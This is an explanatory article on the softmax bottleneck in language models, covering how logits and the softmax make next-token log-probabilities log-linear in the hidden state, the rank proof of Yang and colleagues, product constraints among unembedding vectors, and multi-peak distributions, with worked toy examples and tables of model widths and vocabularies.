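# The softmax bottleneck and the log-linear structure of language model next-token predictions

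## From the last hidden state to next-token probabilities

The softmax bottleneck is a limit on the probability distributions that a language model can output. A language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every token (unit of text) that could come next. Almost every current model multiplies a vector computed from the text by a fixed matrix to get one score per token, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The vector usually has a few thousand entries, while the matrix often has more than a hundred thousand rows, so the scores cannot all vary independently and the model cannot output some probability distributions.

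The same two operations make the logarithm of the ratio of two next-token probabilities a linear function of the last hidden state. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, rely on this linearity when they look for a direction that stands for a concept such as gender or grammatical number.

### Tokens and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or single bytes. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary, and its size is V. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, commonly with byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Each prediction is a probability distribution over these V tokens.

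Most language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides into three parts. The input stage looks up a vector of d numbers for each token and incorporates the token's position. A stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks then updates these vectors. Within each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier positions, and a feedforward layer adds a nonlinear function of the vector at each position. The hidden width d is the same throughout the stack (512 in the original 2017 transformer). The final part is the output layer, which many papers call the language modelling head or LM head.

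The hidden state h is the vector of d numbers that the output layer receives at the final position of the context. It is normally the output of a normalisation step after the last block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d entries and divides by their standard deviation, while a common variant only divides by their root mean square. Networks usually also rescale each entry by a learned factor. Normalisation restricts the values h can take. For example, the root-mean-square version fixes the vector's length before the learned rescaling. The proofs in the next sections let h be any vector of d numbers, so anything they rule out is also impossible for a real model.

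### Logits and the softmax

For every token i the output layer holds an unembedding vector uᵢ, also of d numbers. Training sets these vectors, and afterwards they are the same for every context. The score of token i, its logit, is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the hidden state (multiply matching entries and add up the results), plus a constant bᵢ in some models:

zᵢ = uᵢ · h + bᵢ

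The constant, or bias, raises or lowers a token's logit by the same amount in every context. Many models omit it, and adding one is equivalent to giving h an extra entry that always equals 1. Stacking the unembedding vectors as rows gives a matrix U, often written W, with V rows and d columns. The logits are then z = Uh + b.

The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

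pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)

Dividing by the sum Z, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one. Since an exponential is always positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero, although the probability may be too small to matter. Tokens with higher logits always get higher probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

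A model's predictions therefore do not determine its unembedding vectors. Subtracting a fixed vector a from every uᵢ lowers every logit by a · h, which cancels in the softmax. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, use this freedom to find versions of U that lose less accuracy when stored at low precision. They first checked the cancellation on real models without compression. For the six with a purely linear output layer, the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the original and shifted predictions was roughly one billionth or less, which is rounding error. An individual unembedding vector is thus partly arbitrary, but the difference between two of them is not, because the shift leaves it unchanged.

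Some models use a single matrix for input and output, so the vector the input stage looks up for a token is also the token's unembedding vector. Sharing the matrix saves V × d weights. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the configuration files of 39 open models for *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, and the models that share the matrix are mostly the smaller ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 shares it at 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters but uses two matrices at 9 billion. IBM's Granite 3 models share it even at 8 billion.

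Google's Gemma 4 departs from the scheme in a more relevant way, passing each logit through a soft cap based on the hyperbolic tangent, with a threshold of 30. The usual form of such a cap is 30 × tanh(z/30), which barely changes a logit of 2.5 (to 2.49) but reduces one of 25 to about 20.5. The capped logits are no longer linear in h, so exact statements about linear output layers do not carry over to Gemma 4 unchanged.

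### A four-token example

A toy model with d = 2 and V = 4 is small enough to work through by hand. It has no bias, and its numbers are invented for the purpose:

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit for h = (1, 0.5) | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.644 |
| queen | (2, -1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.237 |
| man | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.087 |
| woman | (0, -1) | -0.5 | 0.61 | 0.032 |

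The first coordinate separates the royal tokens from the rest, and the second separates male from female. Suppose the context is "The crown passed to the new" and the blocks have turned it into h = (1, 0.5), which points towards royalty and, less strongly, towards male. The logit of king is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the other three logits are computed the same way. The exponentials of all four add up to Z = 18.92, and dividing each one by Z gives the probabilities in the last column. To write the next token, a program either takes the most probable one or samples from these probabilities.

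The odds of one token against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For king against queen, the odds are 0.644 / 0.237, about 2.72, and the log-odds are 1. The log-odds equal the difference between the two logits, 2.5 − 1.5, because the shared normaliser cancels in the ratio.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The toy U has four rows but rank 2, because the vector for woman is minus the vector for man, and the vector for king is the vector for queen plus twice the vector for man. The next section proves that a table of logits for many contexts also has rank at most d if there is no bias.

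### Why the output layer is a regression

Statisticians knew this calculation as multinomial logistic regression long before language models used it. This standard method predicts which of several categories an observation falls into, for instance which party a voter will choose given age, income and region. Each observation has a feature vector and each category has a weight vector. The inner product of the two is the category's score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In an output layer, the tokens are the categories, the unembedding vectors are the weights and h is the feature vector.

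In an ordinary regression an analyst chooses the features, whereas in a language model the blocks compute them from the context, and training adjusts the blocks and the unembedding vectors together. Freezing the blocks, recording h for many contexts and refitting only U would be a plain multinomial logistic regression with d features and V categories. That problem is convex, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. All the nonlinear processing of the context happens before h, and the blocks affect the probabilities only through the d numbers in h.

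The regression also has a property that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For a given h, the odds between two tokens depend only on those two tokens' logits. If a program bars the toy model from writing king, the remaining probabilities become 0.665 for queen, 0.245 for man and 0.090 for woman, and the odds of queen against man do not change. Economists often object to this property in models of human choice, because a new option tends to draw people away from the options it most resembles. The objection is weaker for a language model, because a change of context can change h and therefore any of the odds.

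Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = uᵢ · h + bᵢ − log Z

and this is the sense in which the model is log-linear: apart from the normaliser, the log-probability of each token is a linear function of h (with a constant added where there is a bias). In statistics the term usually means linear in the weights. An inner product is linear in each of its two vectors, so both readings are correct here, but the one that matters for a trained model, whose weights no longer change, is linearity in h.

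The normaliser Z depends nonlinearly on h, so log-probabilities are not linear in h. Doubling the toy hidden state to (2, 1) doubles every logit, but the probability of king rises from 0.644 to 0.865, so its log-probability goes from −0.44 to −0.15 instead of doubling. A longer h in the same direction makes the distribution more peaked. Programs that generate text often adjust how peaked it is with a setting called temperature, which divides all the logits by a chosen number before the softmax. Where there is no bias, a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling h.

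### Loss and perplexity

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the toy model the loss is 0.44 if the next token is king and 3.44 if it is woman. Averaged over all the times a context occurs, the loss is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of those occurrences in which token i came next. These shares form the context's empirical next-token distribution, q. The average loss is smallest when the model's distribution, p, equals q, so training moves p towards q for each context, as far as the output layer and the other contexts allow.

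Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over n tokens would have a perplexity of n, so perplexity can be read as the effective number of equally likely options. A uniform guess over Qwen3.5 4B's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 248,320, the number of entries in that vocabulary. On text from Wikipedia, Kadav and colleagues measured 10.89 for Qwen3.5 4B, 11.65 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and 60.12 for Gemma 3 4B. These figures do not rank the models fairly because each model cuts the text into its own tokens. Perplexity comparisons are more reliable between versions of a model that share a vocabulary, as they do in most of the experiments on replacement output layers.

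### How large d and V are in practice

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a hidden width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088 for both models. The other rows below contain values that Kadav et al. and Ellis et al. report from the developers' configuration files.

| Model | Year | d | V | V / d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2026 | 1,024 | 248,320 | 242.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2026 | 2,560 | 248,320 | 97.0 |
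| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 4,096 | 248,320 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 | 2,560 | 262,144 | 102.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 2,880 | 201,088 | 69.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 3,072 | 200,064 | 65.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 2025 | 3,072 | 131,072 | 42.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 5,120 | 202,048 | 39.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 4,096 | 100,278 | 24.5 |

Some open models are wider than these. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, where the largest width is that of the Llama and Qwen models with about 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) has a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of 129,280, so V is still about 18 times d.

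Within a model family, V hardly changes with model size. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine models from OPT, Meta's 2022 series, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all with 50,272 tokens. Since d tends to grow with model size, the gap between V and d is usually widest in a family's smallest models, as the three Qwen3.5 rows show. V has often jumped between generations. Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens in 2023, and Llama 4 had 202,048 two years later.

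The relative overhead of a large vocabulary shrinks as the rest of the model grows. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens for their model. They call the overhead negligible above 100 billion parameters and say that a larger vocabulary compresses text better. The matrix U has about 579 million weights in gpt-oss, or 0.5 percent of the 116.8 billion in the larger gpt-oss model. In Qwen3.5 4B it has 636 million, or nearly 16 percent of the nominal 4 billion.

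Published values of V can differ for the same model. Park and colleagues count 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss, while OpenAI gives 201,088. Padding probably explains the difference, since Kadav and colleagues note that the number of rows in an output matrix includes reserved and padded entries. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with d. For most commercial models, neither the width nor the parameter count is public.

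## Proof that a narrow output layer limits the rank of the predictions

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, showed how having fewer hidden dimensions than tokens limits a language model's predictions. They arranged the true log-probabilities of a language in a table with one row per context and one column per token. If the rank of that table is above d + 1, where d is the number of hidden dimensions, no choice of weights makes the model match the table in every context. They wrote about recurrent networks, the standard language models in 2017, but the proof concerns only the output layer, so it applies to transformers too.

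### The table of logits

Take N contexts and stack their hidden states as the rows of a matrix H, which then has N rows and d columns. Without a bias, the logits of all N contexts form the table

L = H Uᵀ

where Uᵀ is the matrix U with its rows and columns swapped. The entry for context c and token i is the inner product of that context's hidden state with uᵢ, exactly as before.

Each row of L holds the logits for one context. That row is a weighted sum of the d columns of U, each a vector of V numbers, and the weights are the entries of the context's hidden state. The columns are the same for every context, so all rows of L are combinations of the same d vectors. The rank of L is therefore at most d, however many contexts the table has. In gpt-oss, d is 2,880 and each row has 201,088 logits. Extra blocks or better attention can change the hidden states but not the number of columns in U,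 so they cannot raise this limit.

### Which logit tables give the right probabilities

Yang and colleagues treat a language as a finite set of contexts, each with a true distribution P* over the next token. They assume that every token has a nonzero probability in every context, since people make errors and use language flexibly. The matrix A holds the logarithms of these probabilities, with a row for each of the N contexts and a column for each of the V tokens.

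A model whose logit table equals A predicts the true probabilities exactly, because the softmax turns each log P* back into P*. Other tables give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every entry of a row doesn't change the softmax output for that context. The constant can differ from row to row. Yang and colleagues write F(A) for the set of all tables that can be made from A by shifting rows this way, and they prove two properties of it.

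Property 1 is that F(A) contains every logit table that gives the true probabilities, and no others. One direction is the cancellation in the softmax. For the other, suppose a table A″ also gives P*. The odds between any two tokens j and k in a context are then the same under A″ and A, so the logit differences are the same too:

A″(c, j) − A″(c, k) = A(c, j) − A(c, k)

Rearranging shows that A″(c, j) − A(c, j) is the same for every token j, so row c of A″ is row c of A plus a constant. Kadav and colleagues' shift of all the unembedding vectors is a special case, in which the constant for each context is −a · h.

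Property 2 is that the ranks of any two tables in F(A) differ by at most one. If A₁ and A₂ are both in F(A), each row of A₁ is a row of A₂ plus a multiple of the all-ones vector. The rows of A₁ are therefore linear combinations of the rows of A₂ and the all-ones vector, so rank(A₁) ≤ rank(A₂) + 1. Swapping A₁ and A₂ gives rank(A₂) ≤ rank(A₁) + 1.

### The theorem

The model matches the true distribution in all N contexts exactly when L is in F(A). Since the rank of L is at most d, F(A) must then contain a table of rank d or less. Proposition 1 of Yang and colleagues states this together with its converse:

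*If the network that computes the hidden states is a universal approximator, some setting of the weights gives P = P\* in every context if and only if d ≥ min rank(A′), where the minimum runs over all tables A′ in F(A).*

A universal approximator is a family of functions flexible enough to imitate any reasonable function. Here it means that the network can assign any vector of d numbers to any context, which Godey and Artzi (2026) assume outright in *Lost in Backpropagation*. The converse then follows because any table of rank d or less factors into an N × d matrix and a d × V matrix, which can serve as H and Uᵀ. A real transformer may not satisfy this assumption because normalisation restricts h, so a large enough d is still necessary for a perfect match but does not guarantee one.

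Corollary 1 is the formal statement of the softmax bottleneck:

*If d < rank(A) − 1, then for any network and any weights there is at least one context in which P ≠ P\*.*

By Property 2, every table in F(A) has rank at least rank(A) − 1. If rank(A) − 1 > d, none of them can be the model's logit table.

The corollary does not cover the case d = rank(A) − 1. We can resolve it by subtracting each row's mean from that row of A. The centred table is in F(A), and it has the lowest rank in F(A), because centring any table in F(A) gives this same table and centring never raises the rank. A perfect match therefore requires d to be at least the rank of the centred table.

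For example, an invented language might have four tokens and four contexts, where token i has probability 0.7 in context i and the other three tokens have 0.1 each. The table A has −0.357 on its diagonal and −2.303 elsewhere, and its rank is 4. After centring, the entries are 1.459 and −0.486, the four rows add up to zero, and the rank is 3. A model could match this language perfectly with d = 3 but not with d = 2.

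The condition rank(A) ≤ d + 1 is necessary but not sufficient in general, although Godey and Artzi give it as both. The table for the first two contexts of the invented language has rank 2, so d = 1 meets the condition. But with d = 1, both rows of logits would be multiples of a single list, and so would the rows after centring. The centred rows (1.459, −0.486, −0.486, −0.486) and (−0.486, 1.459, −0.486, −0.486) are not multiples of one another, so d = 1 cannot produce this table.

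### The limits d, d + 1 and d + 2

The same counting gives the limits for the model's own outputs. A row of log-probabilities is a mixture of the d columns of U, plus the list of biases b if there is one, minus log Z times the all-ones list. The normaliser can therefore add one to the rank, and the bias can add another:

| Table with one row per context | Highest rank without a bias | Highest rank with a bias |
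|---|---|---|
| Logits | d | d + 1 |
| Log-probabilities | d + 1 | d + 2 |
| Log-probabilities after centring each row | d | d + 1 |

The bias case also follows from treating the bias as an extra hidden entry that always equals 1, which makes the effective width d + 1. Corollary 1 then requires rank(A) > d + 2. The extra one or two hardly matter for widths in the thousands, except when estimating d from a measured rank.

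In *Sigsoftmax*, Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) derived the limit of d + 1 by working out which lists of log-probabilities a softmax can output. They also showed that the limit is d if the all-ones list is a linear combination of the columns of U, because the normaliser then adds no new dimension. They attributed the bottleneck to the logarithm undoing the exponential, which leaves the logits plus a constant. A function whose logarithm is nonlinear would not have this limit, and they proposed one to replace softmax.

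*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses centred log-probabilities, which statisticians call the centred log-ratio. Centring removes log Z, so the centred log-probabilities, like the logits, have rank at most d. The paper also states that the probabilities lie in a d-dimensional space, but this uses an arithmetic in which adding two distributions means multiplying them token by token and rescaling. In ordinary arithmetic, the rank of the probabilities can exceed d. In the four-token example from the previous section, the hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) give a table of probabilities with the full rank of 4, although d is 2.

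### A check on the four-token example

The table below adds two hidden states to the one worked out in the previous section. The tokens are always in the order king, queen, man, woman.

| Hidden state | Logits | log Z | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2.94 | −0.44, −1.44, −2.44, −3.44 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1.5, −2.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.94 | −2.44, −3.44, −0.44, −1.44 |
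| (0, 1) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.82 | −0.82, −2.82, −0.82, −2.82 |

The hidden state (0, 1) is the sum of the other two, and its logits are the sum of their logits. The top two rows of logits are not multiples of each other, so the table of logits has rank 2, which is d.

The log-probabilities do not add up in this way. Adding the top two rows gives −2.88, −4.88, −2.88, −4.88, and the bottom row is higher than this by 2.06 in every column. This gap is 2.94 + 0.94 − 1.82, the part of the normalisers that does not cancel. A linear combination of the three rows therefore gives the all-ones list. No linear combination of the logit rows can do so, because the logits of man and woman always have opposite signs. The table of log-probabilities thus has rank 3, which is d + 1. Adding more hidden states cannot raise the rank to 4, even though the table has four columns.

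### What the theorem leaves open

Corollary 1 guarantees an error in at least one context, but that error could be tiny, and the corollary does not determine how many contexts are affected or how much the loss rises. If the network is flexible enough, a model can match many contexts perfectly as long as their rows of A together have rank at most d. Any d contexts satisfy this condition, whatever their distributions.

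The assumption of positive probabilities also matters when researchers replace the true distribution with counts from a text. Most tokens never follow a given context in any finite text, so most counts are zero, and zero has no logarithm. Godey and Artzi therefore state their rank condition only for the case where every count is positive. A softmax cannot output exactly zero at any width, so it cannot exactly match the raw counts even when d equals V. This limit does not come from the rank of the output layer, and a model's probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero.

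The proof's restriction to finitely many contexts is a less serious limitation. Yang and colleagues point out that for an infinite language, one can take a finite subset of contexts whose rank is too high and apply the corollary to that subset. The proof still does not give the rank of A for a real language.

### The high-rank hypothesis

Yang and colleagues separately hypothesize that A has a high rank for natural language, and suggest that it could be as high as V. At the time, widths were in the hundreds and vocabularies ran to about 100,000. They say the hypothesis is difficult, if not impossible, to prove rigorously because nobody has access to the true distribution, but they give three reasons for believing it.

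The first argument is that language depends heavily on context. The word "north" often comes before "korea" or "korean" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on the domestic history of the United States. They expect many subtle dependencies like this to produce a high rank. But strong dependence on context does not guarantee a high rank. In the toy model, the odds of king against queen can take any positive value, yet the logits have rank 2. Rank is the number of independent ways the log-probabilities vary, so the argument holds only if there are also many dependencies that are not combinations of each other.

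Their second reason is that if A had a low rank, every distribution could be produced by weighting, adding and negating a few hundred basic components of meaning, and they know of nothing in linguistics or cognitive science that could serve as these components. This argument seems weaker to me than it looks, because the components of a low-rank table need not correspond to anything a person could name.

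*Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) proves that large matrices generated by a broad class of smooth functions are close to low-rank ones, however many underlying factors generate the data. Udell and Townsend warn against reading meaning into low rank, such as by explaining film ratings through a handful of genres. By the same reasoning, the lack of a recognisable set of basic meanings is weak evidence against low rank.

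The third reason is that their mixture of softmaxes, an output layer without the rank limit, had a lower perplexity than standard models on several benchmarks. This evidence is indirect, since a new output layer can help for reasons other than rank. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which a logit table of rank 2,560 closely fit the next-token counts of about 84,000 contexts.

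### Exact rank and closeness to a low-rank table

The hypothesis is very likely true if it refers to exact rank, but then it is not very informative. Udell and Townsend note that random matrices almost surely have full rank. Adding random noise in the ninth decimal place to every entry of a rank-2 table would give it full rank, even though the change is negligible. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the true log-probabilities of a language had an exact rank of only a few thousand. The practical question is whether some table of rank d + 1 is close to A, and the answer depends on how one measures closeness.

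Udell and Townsend measure the error of an approximation by the largest error in any single entry. They define the ε-rank of a table as the lowest rank of any table that differs from it by at most ε in every entry. They prove that, for any n × n table X, a table of rank about 72 log(2n + 1) / ε² is enough to bring every entry within ε times the spectral norm of X, which is the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. The identity matrix has ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere and a spectral norm of 1. With as many rows as gpt-oss has tokens, its exact rank is 201,088, but a rank of about 23,000 is enough to get every entry within 0.2. If the error is measured by the spectral norm instead, every table of lower rank than the identity has an error of at least 1, which is no better than a table of zeros. The theorem is of little direct use for A, because tables of log-probabilities have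 very large spectral norms.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables from the logits that the open model OLMo-7b gives after many combinations of a prompt and a continuation. They approximated these tables at ranks from 5 to 500 and measured the error as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's own distributions. The error fell as a power of the rank, and in much the same way for tables with up to 16 times fewer entries. The rank limit of the output layer does not explain this result, because the tables cover continuations of many tokens.

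Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, derived a minimum for the error between A and the model's log-probabilities. The sum of the squared errors over all entries is at least the sum of the squares of A's singular values after the first d + 1. The singular values are non-negative numbers, listed in decreasing order, that measure how much of the table each successive rank accounts for. Ganea and colleagues also point out that the squared error gives too much weight to rare tokens. Predicting 0.0001 instead of 0.00001 produces the same squared error as predicting 0.5 instead of 0.05, although the second mistake usually affects the loss far more.

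In the invented language with four contexts, an exact match can be impossible even though the loss stays close to its minimum. With d = 2, suppose the four tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the hidden state in each context is 1.386 times the vector of the most likely token. The exponentials of the logits are then 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The true probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the model predicts the correct most likely token in every context.

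For these unembedding vectors, no other hidden states would give a lower loss. Ganea and colleagues proved that the best hidden state makes the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's probabilities, equal to the average weighted by the true ones. In context 1 both averages are (0.6, 0). The loss is 1.001 and the perplexity is 2.72, compared with 0.940 and 2.56 for a perfect model. The sum of squared errors in the log-probabilities is 5.16, while the minimum for any model with d = 2 is 3.79. Nearly two thirds of the 5.16 comes from the tokens that receive a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.1.

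## Which next-token distributions a narrow output layer can and cannot produce

The rank theorem guarantees that a narrow output layer gets some context wrong when the true distributions are varied enough, but it does not identify which distributions the layer cannot produce. Once training has fixed the unembedding vectors, a little algebra identifies them exactly. Which distributions the layer could produce with the best possible set of vectors is a separate question, and results on the two questions can look contradictory when they are not.

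### Products of probabilities that never change

Give every token i a weight cᵢ, which can be positive, negative or zero. Choose the weights so that they add up to zero and also cancel the unembedding vectors:

c₁ + … + c_V = 0 and c₁u₁ + … + c_V u_V = 0

Now multiply each token's log-probability, uᵢ · h + bᵢ − log Z, by its weight and add up the results. The hidden state drops out because the weighted vectors cancel, and log Z drops out because the weights add up to zero. What remains is

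Σ cᵢ log pᵢ = Σ cᵢ bᵢ

The right-hand side does not contain h, so it is the same in every context. Raising each probability pᵢ to the power cᵢ and multiplying the results therefore always gives the same constant, which is 1 if there is no bias.

The weights are V unknowns that must satisfy one equation for their sum and d equations for the entries of the vectors. If the unembedding differences span d dimensions, these d + 1 equations are independent, which leaves V − 1 − d independent lists of weights. Each list fixes the value of one product. For gpt-oss, this gives 198,207 constraints, while h has only 2,880 entries.

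If h can be any vector, the output layer can produce every distribution that satisfies the constraints and gives every token a positive probability. The log-probabilities of such a distribution, minus the biases, are a linear combination of the columns of U and the all-ones vector. The coefficients of the columns of U form a hidden state that produces the distribution exactly.

Most of these constraints involve many tokens. If the vectors have no special alignments, each constraint involves at least d + 2 tokens, and the model can give any d + 1 tokens any odds relative to each other. The formula then determines the probabilities of the remaining tokens, which may be higher than those of the chosen tokens. Special alignments create constraints that involve far fewer tokens.

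The four-token model has an alignment of this kind. With d = 2 and V = 4 it has one constraint. Weights of 1 for king and woman and −1 for queen and man cancel the vectors, since (2, 1) + (0, −1) and (2, −1) + (0, 1) both equal (2, 0). Therefore, in every context,

p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

For the hidden state (1, 0.5) both products are 0.0206.

If the model gives king and woman the same probability p, the probabilities of queen and man must multiply to p². Two positive numbers whose product is p² add up to at least 2p, so the four probabilities add up to at least 4p, and p cannot exceed 25 percent. The model reaches 25 percent only at h = (0, 0), where all four tokens are equally likely. King and woman have equal logits only when h has the form (x, −x), and p falls as h moves away from the origin along this line. For example, h = (1, −1) gives queen 77.6 percent and king and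 woman 10.5 percent each.

When p(king) and p(woman) are unequal, their square roots add up to at most 1, by the same argument. If p(king) is 70 percent, p(woman) is at most 2.7 percent.

Biases change the constant, but it is still the same in every context. For example, suppose biases make the product of the probabilities of king and woman e⁴ times the product for queen and man. In an equal split between king and woman, the maximum probability of each word then rises from 25 to 44 percent. In an equal split between queen and man, it falls from 25 to 6 percent.

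### Distributions with several peaks

Two quite different words can be equally likely to come next in a sentence. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give the example of a jester who must decide whether to bow first to the woman or to the king, so the next word should be *woman* or *king*. To give both a high logit, the hidden state has to point towards the midpoint of their vectors. If the vectors for *woman*, *king*, *queen* and *man* form a parallelogram, *queen* and *man* have the same midpoint, so the model cannot rank both *woman* and *king* above both *queen* and *man*.

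Chang and McCallum expect the unembeddings of king, queen, man and woman to nearly form a parallelogram in trained models. A context that makes queen more likely than king usually makes woman more likely than man by a similar factor, and training encodes this by making the queen-minus-king and woman-minus-man differences nearly equal.

Their first theorem covers any N tokens whose vectors are nonzero, linearly dependent and all on one side of a hyperplane (a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions) through the origin. Some subset of these tokens can never have positive logits that all exceed the logits of the rest. The linear dependence can be rearranged so that both sides have only positive coefficients, which makes a weighted sum of one group's logits equal to a weighted sum of another group's. If the group with the larger total of coefficients had logits that were all positive and all above the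 other group's, its weighted sum would be larger, which contradicts the equation.

The condition about positive logits matters because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, not on their signs. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since the last is the sum of the other two. But h = (−1, −1) gives them logits of −1, −1 and −2, so the first two rank on top, which the theorem was supposed to rule out. Linear dependence alone is therefore not enough to block a ranking. If the coefficients on both sides have the same total, as in the product constraints, the two groups have the same weighted average logit, and neither can lie wholly above the other, whatever the signs. The parallelogram meets this condition, so the conclusion about king and woman still holds.

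Chang and McCallum point out that an exact parallelogram blocks such a pair however large d is. A wider layer has room for vectors that form no parallelogram, but training won't necessarily find them.

Real vectors satisfy such relations only approximately. If king + woman − queen − man leaves a small residual vector ε, then

p(king) × p(woman) = exp(ε · h) × p(queen) × p(man)

and the hidden state can loosen the constraint by pointing along ε. Chang and McCallum's second theorem bounds how far this can go. In their example the residual is shorter than 0.01 and the hidden state no longer than 20, so ε · h is below 0.2. No hidden state can then give king and woman logits of at least 0.3 while it keeps queen and man below 0.2. In terms of probabilities, the ceiling for an equal split rises only from 25 to 26 percent. Giving king and woman 45 percent each would take ε · h of about 4.4, and hence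 a residual of at least 0.22 at the same length of h.

To test the effect on a trained model, Chang and McCallum took groups of four words related by analogy, inserted two of the four into a template sentence and fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict which of the two came last. They froze the unembedding vectors and tested on word pairs absent from the training set. The words in a diagonal pair, such as king and woman, are at opposite corners of the parallelogram, while those in an edge pair, such as king and queen, are at adjacent corners. The table gives the perplexities for the standard softmax and for a mixture of three softmaxes, which can give each peak its own hidden vector.

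| Relation | Softmax, diagonal | Softmax, edge | Mixture, diagonal | Mixture, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3.30 | 2.42 | 2.18 | 2.26 |
| Capitals of the world | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| City and state | 2.25 | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Family | 2.95 | 2.38 | 2.82 | 2.27 |

Two equally likely words should give a perplexity of 2. The lower values probably arise because some words span several tokens and the later tokens are easy to guess.

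The softmax did worse on diagonal pairs for three of the four relations, as expected from the geometry. It did no worse on them for cities and states, but the mixture still helped there, so the parallelogram cannot explain the whole gain. For family words, the relation that includes king and woman, the mixture barely improved the diagonal pairs.

One of Chang and McCallum's examples also shows how far GPT-2 is from an exact parallelogram. The sentence mentions Paris and Germany and says that the speaker loves one of the places more. The fine-tuned softmax model gave Paris 89.3 percent, France 4.5 percent and Germany 3.3 percent, which leaves at most about 3 percent for Berlin. An exact parallelogram would require p(Paris) × p(Germany) to equal p(France) × p(Berlin), but the first product was more than 20 times the second. With a residual that large, these four tokens alone would allow Paris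 and Germany about 40 percent each, so the strict limit does not explain why Germany got 3.3 percent. Either other tokens prevented a more even split or fine-tuning did not find the hidden state that produces it. Chang and McCallum note that a model may fail to learn the best hidden state even where one exists.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, a follow-up paper by Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), adds an example in which the context doesn't list the possible next words. After "My favorite actor is Ryan", both Reynolds and Gosling are reasonable. The paper also reports that GPT-3.5, a far larger OpenAI model, still has the problem. GPT-3.5's unembedding vectors are not public, so we can't tell from a wrong prediction alone whether the cause is a geometric limit or an ordinary failure to learn.

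### What the model predicts instead

When the output layer cannot produce the true distribution, the hidden state with the lowest loss is the one that meets Ganea and colleagues' condition, which requires the average unembedding vector to be the same under the model's distribution as under the true one.

In the four-token model, the average vector is (1, 0) both for a context where king and woman each have a true probability of 50 percent and for one where queen and man do. The best hidden state is (0, 0) for both, so the model predicts 25 percent for every token in both contexts. Its perplexity is 4, and a perfect model's would be 2. The loss rises if the hidden state moves away from (0, 0) in either context, so lowering the loss does not separate the two contexts at the output.

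This many-to-one relation can also run backwards. Given the output for h = (1, 0.5), and assuming that h minimises the loss for its context, the true distribution must have the same average vector. Solving for all distributions that do gives a range for each token:

| Token | Model's probability | Possible true probability |
|---|---|---|
| king | 64.4% | 61.2% to 73.1% |
| queen | 23.7% | 15.0% to 26.9% |
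| man | 8.7% | 0% to 11.9% |
| woman | 3.2% | 0% to 11.9% |

"King" and "queen" must both have nonzero true probabilities, while either "man" or "woman" could have a true probability of zero. The model ranks "man" above "woman", but the true order could be the reverse.

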